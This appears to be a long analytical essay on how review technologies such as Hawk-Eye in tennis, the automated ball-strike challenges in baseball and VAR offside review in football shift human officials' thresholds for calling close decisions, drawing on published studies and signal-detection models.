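Almog and colleagues sorted the balls that landed within 100 mm of a line into ten 20 mm strips, five on each side. They estimated how much the error rate in each strip changed under review, adjusting for the ball's speed, the score, the round and the level of the tournament.

Before review was introduced, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed in the strip just outside the line. Under review, that error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls in the strip just inside the line was 4.1 points lower. Across both strips, officials called 42.8% of balls in before review and 49.0% under it.

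Neither change in error rates is estimated precisely. The first has a p-value of 0.052 and the second 0.256, so chance could fairly easily have produced the second. Only about 560 balls landed within 20 mm of a line in the matches before review, with fewer than 300 on each side.

The researchers put more weight on a contrast across the line, the change in the error rate just outside minus the average change in the two nearest strips inside. If officials had only become more careful, errors would have fallen on both sides and the contrast would be near zero. If they had only lowered their threshold for calling a ball in, errors would have risen outside and fallen inside, and the contrast would be large. The contrast was 14.5 points (p = 0.034). This implies that errors on balls landing 20 to 40 mm inside the line fell by nearly 8 points, more than in the strip touching the line.

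On the very closest balls, officials don't seem to have made fewer mistakes overall. About half of these balls were in, so a rise of 8.6 points in one error rate and a fall of 4.1 points in the other would mean roughly 2 more errors per 100 calls. That estimate is too uncertain to show that calling got worse, but it is no evidence that officials saw these balls any better. Similarly, an earlier version of the paper plotted the chance of an "in" call against where the ball landed, and near the line the curve was about equally steep in both periods, as one would expect if officials had changed only their threshold for calling a ball in.

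### Errors across the wider band

Officials did better on balls a little farther from the line. The table gives errors per 100 calls for all balls landing within 100 mm of the line, calculated from the raw counts that Almog and colleagues published.

| | No review | Review, initial calls | Review, final calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
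| All errors | 13.88 | 12.47 | 9.02 |

Before review was introduced, officials made about three mistaken "out" calls for every two mistaken "in" calls. Under review, they made almost equal numbers of each in their initial calls. Players' challenges then corrected 297 of the 879 mistaken "in" calls (33.8%) and 192 of the 890 mistaken "out" calls (21.6%).

Final errors fell by about a third, or 4.9 per 100 calls. Hawk-Eye corrections removed about 3.4 of these errors, and better initial calls by officials prevented about 1.4. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, made the same distinction to Kellogg Insight, saying that the study examines how good the umpires are and that "final decisions are way better."

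The same counts give d' and c if "in" is treated as the "yes" answer. Before review, officials called "in" on 84.9% of the balls that were in and 12.4% of those that were out, for a d' of 2.19 and a c of 0.06. Under review, the rates were 88.2% and 13.2%, for a d' of 2.30 and a c of −0.04. Across the wider band, the threshold fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation and sensitivity rose by about as much. These figures mix easy balls with hard ones and don't adjust for differences between the tournaments, so both changes are only rough estimates.

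With adjustments, the overall error rate for balls landing within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8% of its starting level. The standard error is 0.8 points, so the true change could be zero. In January 2024, Almog and colleagues presented the 8% improvement as one of their main findings, and Kellogg Insight reported it as such. In the November 2026 version, they call it a secondary outcome that isn't statistically significant. The estimate is still evidence against a large decline in accuracy, since it makes an increase in the error rate of more than about half a point unlikely.

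### Serves and early rounds

The average combines different results for serves and other shots. In the 2024 version, the error rate on serves landing within 20 mm of a line rose by 7.3 percentage points, or 22.9%. In a later version, the error rate on all serves within 100 mm didn't change, while the rate on other shots fell by 2.3 points, about a sixth of its starting level.

Serves average 150 km/h, against 83 km/h for other shots, but officials know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. This advantage seems to outweigh the speed. Before review, officials got 25.7% of the closest calls wrong on the slowest quarter of serves, compared with 40% on the fastest quarter of other shots, even though those serves were faster.

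The difference between serves and other shots fits the rational inattention model, in which an official who can't see better by concentrating harder mostly moves the threshold for calling a ball out. In a long rally, attention can wander, and the prospect of a public reversal may keep officials more alert. Martin described serves and rallies to Kellogg Insight as "really different attentional problems." However, the study did not measure attention, and serves and other shots also tend to land in different places.

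The shift near the line also looks larger in early rounds than in quarterfinals, semifinals and finals. Tournaments reward good officials with later matches, and one official told the researchers that some line judges aren't full professionals and that more of these judges work in the early rounds. If early-round officials find the balls harder to judge, the private-cost model predicts this pattern, because the same change in costs changes more calls when the evidence is weak.

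The stakes are also higher in later rounds. Almog and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of stakes by comparing the prestigious Masters 1000 tournaments with smaller ones, which have lower stakes but many of the same officials. They found no similar pattern, which is mild evidence against stakes as the explanation. But the estimates for early and late rounds are too imprecise to show that the rounds differ at all.

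### Reactions within a match

Officials also seem to have adjusted their calls during a match. Almog and colleagues checked whether a crew's calls on balls within 20 mm of a line depended on how often Hawk-Eye had already overturned the crew that day. After the stadium screen showed that an "in" call was wrong, officials became less likely to call later close balls in, and they became more likely to do so after an overturned "out" call.

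The reaction to an overturned "out" call was stronger by 10.3 percentage points per reversal (p = 0.011). When the researchers estimated separate effects for the first, second and later reversals, the gaps were 12.5, 17.8 and 15.6 points, but they were not jointly statistically significant (p = 0.151).

Part of the pattern could appear even if nobody reacted to anything. The average match under review had fewer than five balls within 20 mm of a line, and the analysis compares each call with the others from the same match. If a crew calls one of five balls out early, its calls on the other four will tend to look generous by comparison.

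Comparing overturned calls with failed challenges removes much of this problem, because a failed challenge to an "out" call also means that the crew had called an earlier ball out. Officials shifted 11.5 points further towards "in" after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call than after it upheld one (p = 0.004). For "in" calls, the extra shift towards "out" was 6.7 points (p = 0.078). Being shown to be wrong therefore seems to affect later calls, beyond any effect of having made the original call. However, players still choose what to challenge, and may do so more boldly when they sense that a crew is struggling. The researchers describe the result as suggestive rather than as a test of cause.

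### How far review explains the change

Review was not randomly assigned to tournaments. Almost all the matches without review were played before the matches with it, so anything else that changed in men's tennis between 2005 and 2008 could have affected the calls. The data don't identify the officials, so they can't be used to check whether the tour retrained its line judges or hired different ones in those years.

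The study has no control group of officials who worked through the same years without review. Clay-court tournaments might have provided one, since they did not adopt challenges. The study leaves them out because the data don't show which calls umpires changed after inspecting ball marks, and because television viewers saw Hawk-Eye's results at these tournaments.

The result held up under several changes to the analysis. Adjusting for speed, score, round and tournament level changed the rise in errors just outside the line only from 8.5 to 8.6 points. The difference between the two sides of the line also remained after accounting for which players were on court and whether the shot was a serve. The same pattern appeared in the first year or so of review and afterward.

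A stricter test compares each tournament only with itself. Six events, including Indian Wells, Miami and Cincinnati, appear in the data both with and without review. Limiting the analysis to these events lowers the contrast from 14.5 to 10.2 points and raises the p-value from 0.034 to 0.152. Leaving out one event at a time gives contrasts between 7.7 and 12.5 points, so no single tournament produces the result.

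A shift of 10.2 points would still be large, but the smaller sample makes the estimate less certain. The drop from 14.5 points also suggests that part of the original difference may have come from comparing different kinds of tournament. Officials probably did lean further towards "in" under review, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

The timing offers some further support. Before review was introduced, the share of close balls that officials called "in" was falling by 0.62 percentage points a month, and afterwards it rose by 0.61 points a month (p = 0.002 for the difference). A slow change in the sport could explain a difference in averages more easily than a reversal of the trend. But the earlier trend comes from only seven tournaments, mostly in 2005, and the calculation treats matches at the same tournament as independent, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

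### Why officials leaned towards "in"

Even if review caused the shift, it brought several changes at once. Officials faced immediate public reversals, new rulings after mistaken "out" calls, and regular feedback on their accuracy. A leading official who had helped introduce Hawk-Eye on the men's tour told Almog and colleagues that umpires had not been instructed to call more balls in. Such an instruction alone would have explained the shift.

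Most of the evidence fits the idea that umpires want to avoid awkward reversals. That would make them lean towards "in", since an "in" call never forces them to decide what to do about an interrupted rally. It would also make them react more strongly, within a match, to an overturned "out" call. The gradual change also fits, because officials may have needed to experience a few of these rulings, or watch colleagues do so, before they learned to dread them.

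Officials might instead have been relying on the machine to correct their mistakes. Review caught a larger share of mistaken "in" calls. With the measured correction fractions and no penalty for a reversal, the private-cost formula lowers the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.46.

The other results fit this explanation less well. An official who relies on correction has less reason to concentrate, yet overall accuracy didn't clearly fall and may have improved. Such an official should also not mind having an "in" call overturned, but crews that had one overturned became more reluctant to call balls in. Players also challenged the two kinds of mistake at similar rates when the ball was very close to the line, so the advantage of leaning towards "in" was small on the balls where officials' calls changed most.

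Officials might also have been unlearning an old bias. Moving balls tend to look farther along their path than they are. As this would predict, David Whitney and colleagues (2008) found that officials at Wimbledon in 2007 mistakenly called balls out more often than they mistakenly called them in. The tennis figures from before review show the same bias. Officials called only 42.8% of the closest balls in, although about half were in. Under review, the figure rose to 49.0%, close to the true share.

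On this account, the shift corrected a fault and was not caused by fear of reversals. This explains where the threshold ended up, which is a coincidence under the other accounts. It also explains why the change was gradual, since people need time to unlearn a habit.

It is hard to say what taught officials to call more balls in. In the matches studied, challenges exposed 297 mistaken "in" calls and 192 mistaken "out" calls. An official who kept a tally of reversals would have concluded that they were calling too many balls in, and would have called fewer in. To learn the right lesson, officials had to give more weight to each overturned "out" call, as they seem to have done within matches. They may have done this because they already suspected a bias, or because those reversals led to arguments.

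The two explanations can also work together. An official with a long-standing lean towards "out" makes more of the mistakes that lead to awkward rulings, and can reduce them for a while without making many more errors in total. Once the lean is gone, avoiding each further mistaken "out" call means making more than one extra mistaken "in" call. Officials were close to neutral when the data end in 2008, so the data can't show whether they would have gone on to favour "in", as they would if they dreaded having "out" calls overturned, or stayed near neutral.

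A better test would be for some tournaments to replay the point automatically after every overturned "out" call. Umpires would no longer have to make a disputed ruling, but officials' mistakes would still be shown in public and officials would still get feedback on their calls. If officials at those tournaments leaned towards "in" as much as officials elsewhere, the awkwardness of correcting a wrong "out" call couldn't be the main cause.

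### An estimate that shrank and then disappeared

In the January 2024 version of their paper, Almog and colleagues estimated how much umpires disliked being overruled. They used the rational inattention model, estimating the effort of attention from calls made before review and the penalty for a reversal from how calls changed afterwards. On a scale where the penalty for an error that stands is 1, they estimated a penalty of 2.0 for an overturned "out" call and 0.09 for an overturned "in" call. They concluded that umpires cared twice as much about mistaken "out" calls once review began.

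In a later version, the first figure fell to 1.37, meaning that umpires cared 37% more rather than twice as much. The second figure rose from 0.09 to 0.90, which changes the interpretation at least as much. At 0.09, having an "in" call overturned was almost as good as getting it right, so review protected umpires from most of the consequences of that kind of mistake. At 0.90, a reversal was about as bad as an uncorrected error, so review gave them almost no protection.

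The 37% also applies only to mistakes that review overturned. In that version, players challenged 44.9% of mistaken "out" calls. Across all mistaken "out" calls, challenged or not, the average mistake was about 17% worse for an official than before review.

The estimates depend on figures that don't match the counts in the 2026 version. The later of the two estimates assumed that, before review, the ball was in for 84.9% of "in" calls. In the 2026 counts, that share was 89.2%, while 84.9% was the share of in balls that officials called in, so that estimate may have used the wrong percentage. Using the 2026 counts and correction fractions in the same equations gives a cost of about 1.7 for an overturned "out" call and 0.95 for an overturned "in" call.

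In all of these estimates, an overturned "out" call is the worse of the two, but the estimates differ on how much worse. They all rest on the assumption that review changed officials' calls only by changing how bad each error was for them. If officials were in fact unlearning an old bias, that improvement would appear in the estimates as a dislike of mistaken "out" calls. Almog and colleagues left the estimate of embarrassment out of the 2026 version, which reports the shift in errors.

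### From line judges to cameras

Most big tournaments have replaced line judges, whose calls players could challenge, with automated calls from cameras that follow every shot. Wimbledon had combined line judges with challenges since 2007 but switched in 2025, as AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025) reported that July. The French Open, played on clay, was then the notable exception.

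Electronic calling replaces line judges and their thresholds for calling a ball out, but a person still has to step in when the system fails. On July 6, 2025, someone accidentally switched it off for three points of a fourth-round match on Wimbledon's Centre Court. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was one point from a 5–4 lead in the first set when Sonay Kartal of Britain hit a ball that clearly landed past the baseline, and no call came. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped the match and had the point replayed, although the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said he could have ruled on the ball himself.

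Pavlyuchenkova said afterwards that the umpire had told her he thought the ball was out. Kartal won the game, and Pavlyuchenkova, who went on to win the match, felt that the decision to replay the point had favoured the home player.

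## Review requested by the people affected: balls and strikes in baseball

Tennis officials had a reason to dread overturned "out" calls, which left the umpire with an awkward ruling to make. In baseball, when review overturns a ball or a strike, the umpire corrects the count and the rules determine what follows. A wide error, a strike called on a pitch outside the zone, gives the batter a reason to challenge, while a tight error, a ball called on a pitch inside it, gives the pitcher and catcher a reason to challenge. The two sides don't see the pitch equally well or challenge equally often, so review catches more of one error than of the other.

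### The challenge system

Major League Baseball adopted its Automated Ball-Strike System in 2026, after trials that began in July 2019. The home-plate umpire still calls every pitch the batter doesn't swing at. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and they must do so immediately by tapping their head. A screen then shows where the cameras tracked the ball, and the system's ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team that enters an extra inning with none left gets one more.

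Four balls give the batter a walk to first base, and three strikes put the batter out. The count records how many of each the batter has so far, so "3–0" means three balls and no strikes.

The bottom and top of the new zone depend on the batter's height. For a six-foot batter they are 19.4 and 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the zone, so the centre of the ball can pass almost an inch and a half outside the edge. According to Lee and colleagues, the league first tried a zone closer to the three-dimensional one in the rulebook. Players found the resulting calls unfamiliar, and the league then fitted a flat zone to the way umpires already called pitches.

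The league could have let the machine call every pitch, as Korea's top league has done since 2024. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports a 2024 league survey in which players, managers and fans all preferred a challenge system over full automation. Among fans, 47% wanted challenges, 30% wanted human umpires alone and 23% wanted full automation.

From opening day to August 24, players made 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games, and review overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. The figure for the whole season was 54%, according to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026). Players challenged more often as the season went on, from 4.2 times per game before the mid-July All-Star break to 4.6 after it, based on the counts in *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026). Teams challenged even more often in the playoffs, and batters were more successful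 with their challenges than during the regular season, according to *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (Associated Press, 2026).

### Where umpires draw the edge, and how sharply

Lee and colleagues had 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026 to work with. To find where umpires switched from "ball" to "strike", they used the 842,456 pitches that passed within three inches of one edge of the zone and well away from the corners. For each season and each edge, they fitted this curve:

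P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α) / σ))

Here d is how far inside the edge of the official strike zone the pitch passed, in inches, and is negative if the pitch passed outside. The edge already allows for the width of the ball. The parameter α sets the umpire's boundary. An umpire is equally likely to call a ball or a strike at d = −α, so a positive α means that the umpire's zone extends beyond the official one. The parameter σ measures how blurred the umpire's boundary is. The chance of a strike rises from 27% for a pitch σ outside that boundary to 73% for a pitch σ inside it.

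These invented values show how the two parameters affect the errors.

| | α | σ | Strike called on a pitch 1 inch outside | Ball called on a pitch 1 inch inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1.0 | 38% | 18% |
| Boundary moves in | 0.2 | 1.0 | 31% | 23% |
| Boundary gets sharper | 0.5 | 0.8 | 35% | 13% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27% | 18% |

When the boundary moves inward and gets sharper at the same time, wide errors can fall substantially while tight errors stay the same.

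Lee and colleagues projected the umpires' boundary for 2026 by fitting a straight line to the eleven earlier seasons. The actual boundary lay further in than projected, both for the zone as a whole and separately at the bottom, inside (nearer the batter) and outside edges. At the top edge it stayed within the expected range. The boundary moved most at the bottom and outside edges, where umpires had been the most generous to pitchers.

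The boundary between called balls and strikes was about as sharp as projected at all four edges of the strike zone. In signal detection terms, the threshold moved, but sensitivity improved no faster than before. This is evidence against a large change in how closely umpires were watching, since more care should have sharpened the boundary and reliance on the machine should have blurred it. Umpires may already have been concentrating as hard as they usefully could, in which case neither incentive would have had much effect.

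### Which errors fell

Lee and colleagues also counted the errors for six types of pitch. Sinkers and cutters are fastballs that move slightly in flight, and a changeup is a slower pitch thrown to look like a fastball. Wide errors are shown as a share of pitches up to three inches outside the zone, and tight errors as a share of pitches up to three inches inside it.

| | Wide, 2015–25 | Wide, 2026 | Tight, 2015–25 | Tight, 2026 |
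|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Sinker | 43.7% | 25.6% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| Cutter | 44.1% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Slider | 45.1% | 27.8% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Wide errors fell by between a third and a half for every pitch type, a larger drop than the earlier trend in each case. Tight errors barely changed, except on changeups, where they rose by more than a third.

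If the boundary had only moved inward, tight errors should have risen for every pitch type. They didn't, probably because the table compares 2026 with the average of the previous eleven seasons, and umpires had been getting more precise throughout that period. For four-seam fastballs, σ averaged 1.00 inch from 2015 to 2025 and was 0.82 in 2026, about what the earlier trend would have produced. The difference in the table therefore includes a decade of gradual improvement as well as whatever was new in 2026. Much of the gain in accuracy would have come without challenges.

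The same rates give d' and c when "strike" is treated as the "yes" answer. For four-seam fastballs, d' rises from 1.23 to 1.69 and c from −0.41 to −0.17, so umpires still lean towards calling a strike, but less than before. For changeups, d' rises from 1.35 to 1.75 and c from −0.44 to −0.04, so umpires have almost no lean left. The extra tight errors on changeups are consistent with this nearly neutral position.

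"Neutral" here is relative to the 2026 zone, and the result would be different with another zone. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) applies the Korean league's automated zone to calls that human umpires made there in 2022 and 2023. The umpires' calls matched the zone on about 91.5% of pitches, and most of the mismatches were tight errors (strikes called as balls), the reverse of the American pattern. Korean umpires may have been stricter, but the league had also widened its zone by two centimetres, and a larger zone counts more called balls as errors.

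The inward shift did not bring every call closer to the official zone. Umpires have long adjusted their zone to the count. In *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, Green and Daniels analysed more than a million calls from 2009 to 2011 and found that the zone shrank when the batter had two strikes and grew when the batter had three balls. Umpires seemed reluctant to make the call that would end the batter's turn. In the corners of the zone, a two-strike count lowered the chance of a called strike by as much as 19 percentage points.

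In 2026, the umpires' zone was still largest at 3–0 and smallest at 0–2, but it had shrunk at both counts. At 3–0, umpires had been calling strikes on pitches well outside the official zone, so shrinking their zone brought it closer to the official one. At 0–2, their zone was already tight, so shrinking it could take it further from the official one.

Before 2026, umpires tended to favour well-known players. Batters with several All-Star selections tended to get a smaller strike zone than other batters, and pitchers with several tended to get a larger one than other pitchers. These gaps narrowed in 2026, most clearly for batters. An obscure batter can challenge a call as easily as a famous one, which may have made favouritism harder to sustain, but the new zone and stricter grading could also have narrowed the gaps.

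### Which wrong calls players challenge

Most wrong calls go unchallenged even when the team has a challenge left. Lee and colleagues studied calls that were wrong by one to three inches, which is a large miss for an umpire. Batters challenged between 19% and 30% of the incorrect strike calls, depending on the distance, while catchers and pitchers challenged between 31% and 65% of the incorrect ball calls.

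Catchers and pitchers also won more often. In the first four weeks of the season, they won 59% of their challenges, compared with 46% for batters, according to Jomboy Media. Blum reports that catchers were far more successful than batters over the full year. The catcher crouches behind the plate and watches the ball into the glove, while the batter stands to one side and has to decide whether to swing. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimated that players' decisions scattered around a pitch's true position with a standard deviation of 2.9 inches for batters and 1.8 inches for the fielding side. Some of that scatter may be hesitation rather than poor sight, since the two can't be separated in the data.

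Even a player who is fairly sure that the umpire was wrong may have reason to hold back, because a failed challenge can't be used later. Let q be the chance that review overturns the call, G the runs the team would expect to gain from a correction, and L the runs it would expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. A challenge is worth making when

q × G > (1 − q) × L, or q > L / (G + L).

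This is the threshold rule from medicine and line calls, with a needless challenge and a missed one as the two errors.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues compare two called strikes from 2026, both in the first inning with two outs. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a third strike with two runners on base and three balls in the count. A reversal would have loaded the bases and added 0.782 expected runs. Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds took a first-pitch strike with nobody on, and a reversal would have added 0.032. If losing a challenge reduced expected runs by 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration, Marte would have needed a 6% chance of success to justify a challenge, and Lowe a 61% chance.

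Lowe challenged and won. Marte did not challenge, although tracking put the pitch about two and a half inches outside. A batter with typical perception whose impression of that pitch was exactly right would still have put the chance of a reversal at only 39%, because impressions are unreliable and most called strikes are correct. This helps explain Marte's decision, but a 39% chance was far more than he needed to justify a challenge.

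Players generally seem to have been too cautious about challenging calls. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues derived a challenge policy from the first half of the season and applied it to 983 games from the second half. It would have recovered 0.536 expected runs per game for the two teams combined, compared with 0.452 for the players' own decisions. Under the policy, teams would have challenged more often and lost a larger share of their challenges, so a high success rate can mean that a team lets too many wrong calls stand.

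Tennis players came closer than baseball players to the best strategy. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) modelled the same trade-off between correcting the current call and keeping a challenge for later. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, players' behaviour was close to what the model prescribed. Tennis players had to judge only the value of a point, whereas the value of a ball or strike depends on the count, the outs and the runners. Baseball players were also in their first year of challenging calls.

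### What unequal challenges do to an umpire's incentives

The fielding side challenges more wrong calls than the batting side, so a larger share of strikes wrongly called balls is corrected than of balls wrongly called strikes. In the private-cost model, an umpire who dislikes reversals should therefore call more strikes. But over the season, umpires called fewer strikes near the edge of the zone.

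If umpires relied on review to correct their mistakes, they would lean towards calling balls, as they did, and let the catcher object. But they should also have become less careful, and the boundary between called balls and strikes stayed as sharp as the trend predicted. Umpires could instead find overturned strikes more unpleasant than overturned balls, perhaps because some of those strikes wrongly called the batter out. Or the season-wide shift could have come mainly from something other than the threat of reversal.

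Comparisons within a single game offer a better test, because the zone, the umpire and the grading rules stay the same while the pressure from each side changes. The contrast is sharpest when one team has used up its challenges. Suppose the umpire's penalty is 1 for an error that stands and 3 for an error that is overturned. If the batting team has no challenges left and the fielding team would get 40% of wrong ball calls overturned, the average penalty is 1 for a wrong strike call and 1.8 for a wrong ball call. The umpire should then call a strike whenever the chance that the pitch was in the zone exceeds 1 / (1 + 1.8), or 36%. When the teams change places, only wrong strike calls can be overturned. If the batting team would get 25% of them overturned, the average penalty is 1.5 for a wrong strike call and 1 for a wrong ball call, and the threshold for a strike rises to 60%.

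The team that still has challenges gets the benefit of the doubt in both halves of the inning. If the umpire instead treats review as a safety net and doesn't mind being reversed, the thresholds become 63% and 43%, which favors the team that has run out of challenges. If the two kinds of reversal are about equally unpleasant, the direction of the shift can therefore distinguish the two motives, which it couldn't do in tennis.

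Almog and colleagues cite *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that unequal challenge pressure can shift umpires' thresholds within games. The title suggests the first of the two motives, a wish to avoid reversal. One weakness of such comparisons is that a team runs out of challenges by contesting calls that the umpire got right. The umpire may then be less inclined to give that team the next close call for reasons unrelated to avoiding reversal.

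Pressure also varies between teams because some are much better at challenging calls. Blum reports that Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs from overturned calls over the season and Cleveland lost 13.4, according to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. The Los Angeles Dodgers reached the playoffs despite a net loss of 8.5 runs.

### After an overturned call

Umpires adjusted their calls after a reversal, but only briefly. Lee and colleagues compared an umpire's calls after successful and failed challenges at the same edge of the strike zone in the same game. After review changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's strike zone expanded at that edge (p = 0.014). After review changed a strike to a ball, the zone shrank there, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.145). The other three edges showed no significant change, so umpires seem to have corrected the specific judgment that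 was overturned.

The adjustment didn't appear to last into the umpire's next game. Lee and colleagues found no detectable shift in either direction in the pitches before that game's first reversal. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect, and players choose which calls to challenge, so the comparison between overturned and upheld calls isn't random. Still, these results give no evidence that umpires learn much from a single reversal.

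These reactions can't easily explain why umpires called a smaller zone over the whole season. Judging by the success rates from the first four weeks, review changed about three balls to strikes for every two strikes it changed to balls. Umpires who learned from those reversals, or merely reacted to each one, would on balance have called a larger zone.

An umpire who studied the calls of earlier seasons before opening day would have drawn the opposite conclusion, that their own strike zone was too big. By the standard of the new zone, umpires had mistakenly called strikes far more often than they had mistakenly called balls on pitches near the edge.

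### How far review explains the smaller zone

Every umpire got the challenge system and the new zone at the same time, so no group of umpires worked under only one of them. A conscientious umpire who didn't care about being overruled would still have moved towards the new zone, because it was now the rule. Lee and colleagues adjust for changes in the official zone, but they don't claim that the threat of review caused the shift.

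The strike zone's new dimensions explain the shift in umpires' calls better at some edges than at others. The height limits changed, but home plate has long been 17 inches wide, and umpires moved their boundary inward at the sides too. The new zone is flat rather than three-dimensional, which makes it slightly smaller at the sides, because a curving pitch could clip the old zone in front of or behind the flat one. That change seems too small to explain all of the shift at the outside edge, which was among the largest.

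Umpires' published accuracy scores present a simpler version of the problem. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, a notice from the umpire-grading website Umpire Scorecards, explains that the site now judges calls by the new zone and no longer allows a tolerance for doubtful pitches. The site expected this alone to add about 1.5 errors per 100 pitches. Its scores from before 2026 still use the old method.

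Under a labour agreement that took effect in 2025, the league also began grading umpires more strictly, cutting the margin of error around the edge of the strike zone from two inches to three-quarters of an inch. A strike called on a pitch an inch and a half outside now counted as a mistake. This was monitoring rather than review, but it gave umpires a strong reason to stop calling strikes on pitches just off the plate.

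Umpires were already calling fewer strikes on pitches at the edge of the strike zone before challenges began. FanSided, a sports site, reports that the share of these pitches called strikes has fallen by more than a third since 2022, with a drop in 2025. It attributes the drop to umpires knowing that the challenge system was coming. Stricter grading of umpires also fits the timing, and doesn't require assuming that they changed their habits a year early.

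This weakens the comparison with the earlier trend. A straight line fitted to eleven seasons gives the last one little extra weight, so if umpires moved their boundary abruptly in 2025, the line would mostly not reflect the change and the projection for 2026 would be too generous. Part of the gap between the projection and umpires' actual calls in 2026 could then come from the 2025 change. The within-game evidence doesn't have this problem, so it is the better reason to think that review itself affects umpires' thresholds.

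The cause of the rise in walks is also uncertain. FanSided reports that walks became more common early in 2026 and attributes this to the shrinking edge of the zone. The reversals probably didn't cause the rise, since in those weeks they turned more balls into strikes than strikes into balls. A smaller called zone would produce more walks, but so would pitchers who missed by more or batters who swung less because they could now contest a bad strike. The walk rate alone isn't enough to determine how much of the rise came from the umpires, and their share would include their response to the redefined zone and the stricter grading as well as any response to challenges.

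### Monitoring before review, and the effect on skill

In the early 2000s, the league installed QuesTec cameras, which monitored umpires without overruling them, in only some ballparks, so the same umpires worked both with and without them. Lee and colleagues report that Bradbury (2019), in *Monitoring and employee shirking*, found some evidence that monitoring reduced shirking but emphasised how far umpires were already responding to the league's directives. Umpires may also have been responding to directives in 2026, when the league gave them a new definition of a strike along with the threat of reversal.

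Automated help could also make umpires worse at judging the zone if they get out of practice. Almog and colleagues cite Cho's *The Effect of Robot Assistance on Skills* (2024), which examines how umpires' skill declines after automated assistance. An umpire who only relays a machine's calls no longer has to judge each pitch, but under the challenge system umpires still make every call themselves and learn of some of their mistakes within seconds. That may be why their boundary in 2026 was as sharp as expected from the trend, although one season is a short time to lose a skill.

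## Leaving the decision to the review: football and cricket

A baseball umpire calls a pitch after it has crossed the plate, so review can correct a mistaken ball as easily as a mistaken strike. In football, a wrongly flagged offside is harder to correct than a missed one. An attacker is offside if they are nearer the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball to them. Assistant referees watch for this from the touchline. If an assistant flags and the referee stops the attack, no review can establish whether it would have produced a goal, but if the assistant waits, a review can still cancel any goal that follows.

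### What video review can change

A video assistant referee (VAR) watches the broadcast footage in a separate room and checks every potentially match-changing decision without waiting for a challenge. Unlike Hawk-Eye in tennis, the VAR is a person. In its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*, the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes football's laws, limits the VAR to helping with goals, penalties, red cards and cases where the referee punished the wrong player. Competitions may add corner kicks if the correction causes no delay. The referee makes the final decision, often after watching a replay on a pitchside monitor.

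The video assistant referee (VAR) may recommend a review only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious incident that the officials missed. For the first live trials, IFAB's *Video Assistant Referees (VARs)* (2017) told VARs to ask whether a decision was clearly wrong, not whether it was correct.

IFAB foresaw that officials might treat the VAR as a safety net. It told referees to forget the VAR before deciding and remember it afterwards, and not to "take risks" in the hope that the VAR would save them. The current protocol still requires officials to decide "as if there was no VAR". Referees who left decisions open would cause too many reviews, and would have no decision to use if the technology failed.

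### The delayed flag

Close offsides are the exception. In the 2017 handbook, IFAB told assistants that they must always make a decision, but could delay the flag if a player was about to score and they had real doubt about offside. IFAB allowed the delay because nobody can correct a wrong flag once play has stopped.

The threshold rule shows how much review can change an assistant's decisions. Suppose that, without review, wrongly stopping an attack is as bad as wrongly letting it continue. The assistant should then stop play when the chance of offside exceeds 50%. With review, letting an offside attack continue leads only to some wasted running, a cancelled celebration and a small risk of injury. If that is a twentieth as bad as stopping a legitimate attack, the assistant should stop play only when the chance of offside exceeds 1 / (1 + 0.05), or about 95%.

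The threshold for stopping play has moved, but assistants may still judge offside by the same standard as before. An assistant who has held back the flag must still raise it if the attack leads to a goal, a penalty, a free kick, a corner or a throw-in, or if the attacking team keeps the ball. That late flag is the initial decision, which the VAR then checks. Counting only the flags raised during attacks would therefore exaggerate any change in how assistants judge offside.

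The instructions to assistant referees have changed as competitions weighed the drawbacks of waiting to flag. The Premier League's *VAR* (2019) told assistants to wait on tight calls when a chance was imminent, but to flag at once if they were certain. A year later, the Premier League (2020) told them to wait whenever an immediate chance was likely. For 2026/27, the Premier League (2026) again rules out a delay when the assistant is certain that the attacker is clearly offside, and also rules it out when the attack is heading out to the wing.

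### Offside alerts before the flag

Semi-automated offside technology uses cameras to track players. At the 2022 World Cup, it sent its results to the VAR. At the 2026 tournament, it sent clear offsides straight to the officials on the pitch. FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) presents this change partly as a way to prevent injuries while play continues. Assistant referees heard an alert when a player was more than 10 cm offside, according to The Daily Observer's *FIFA introduces advanced offside technology for 2026 World Cup* (2026). Versions tested at earlier tournaments had alerted them only above 50 cm.

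For these offsides, the technology now advises the assistant before the flag goes up, instead of supporting a review afterwards. The assistant has to wait only when the attacker is within 10 cm of the line or the system can't give a clear answer. An assistant who thinks an attacker is well offside but hears no alert also has a reason to hesitate.

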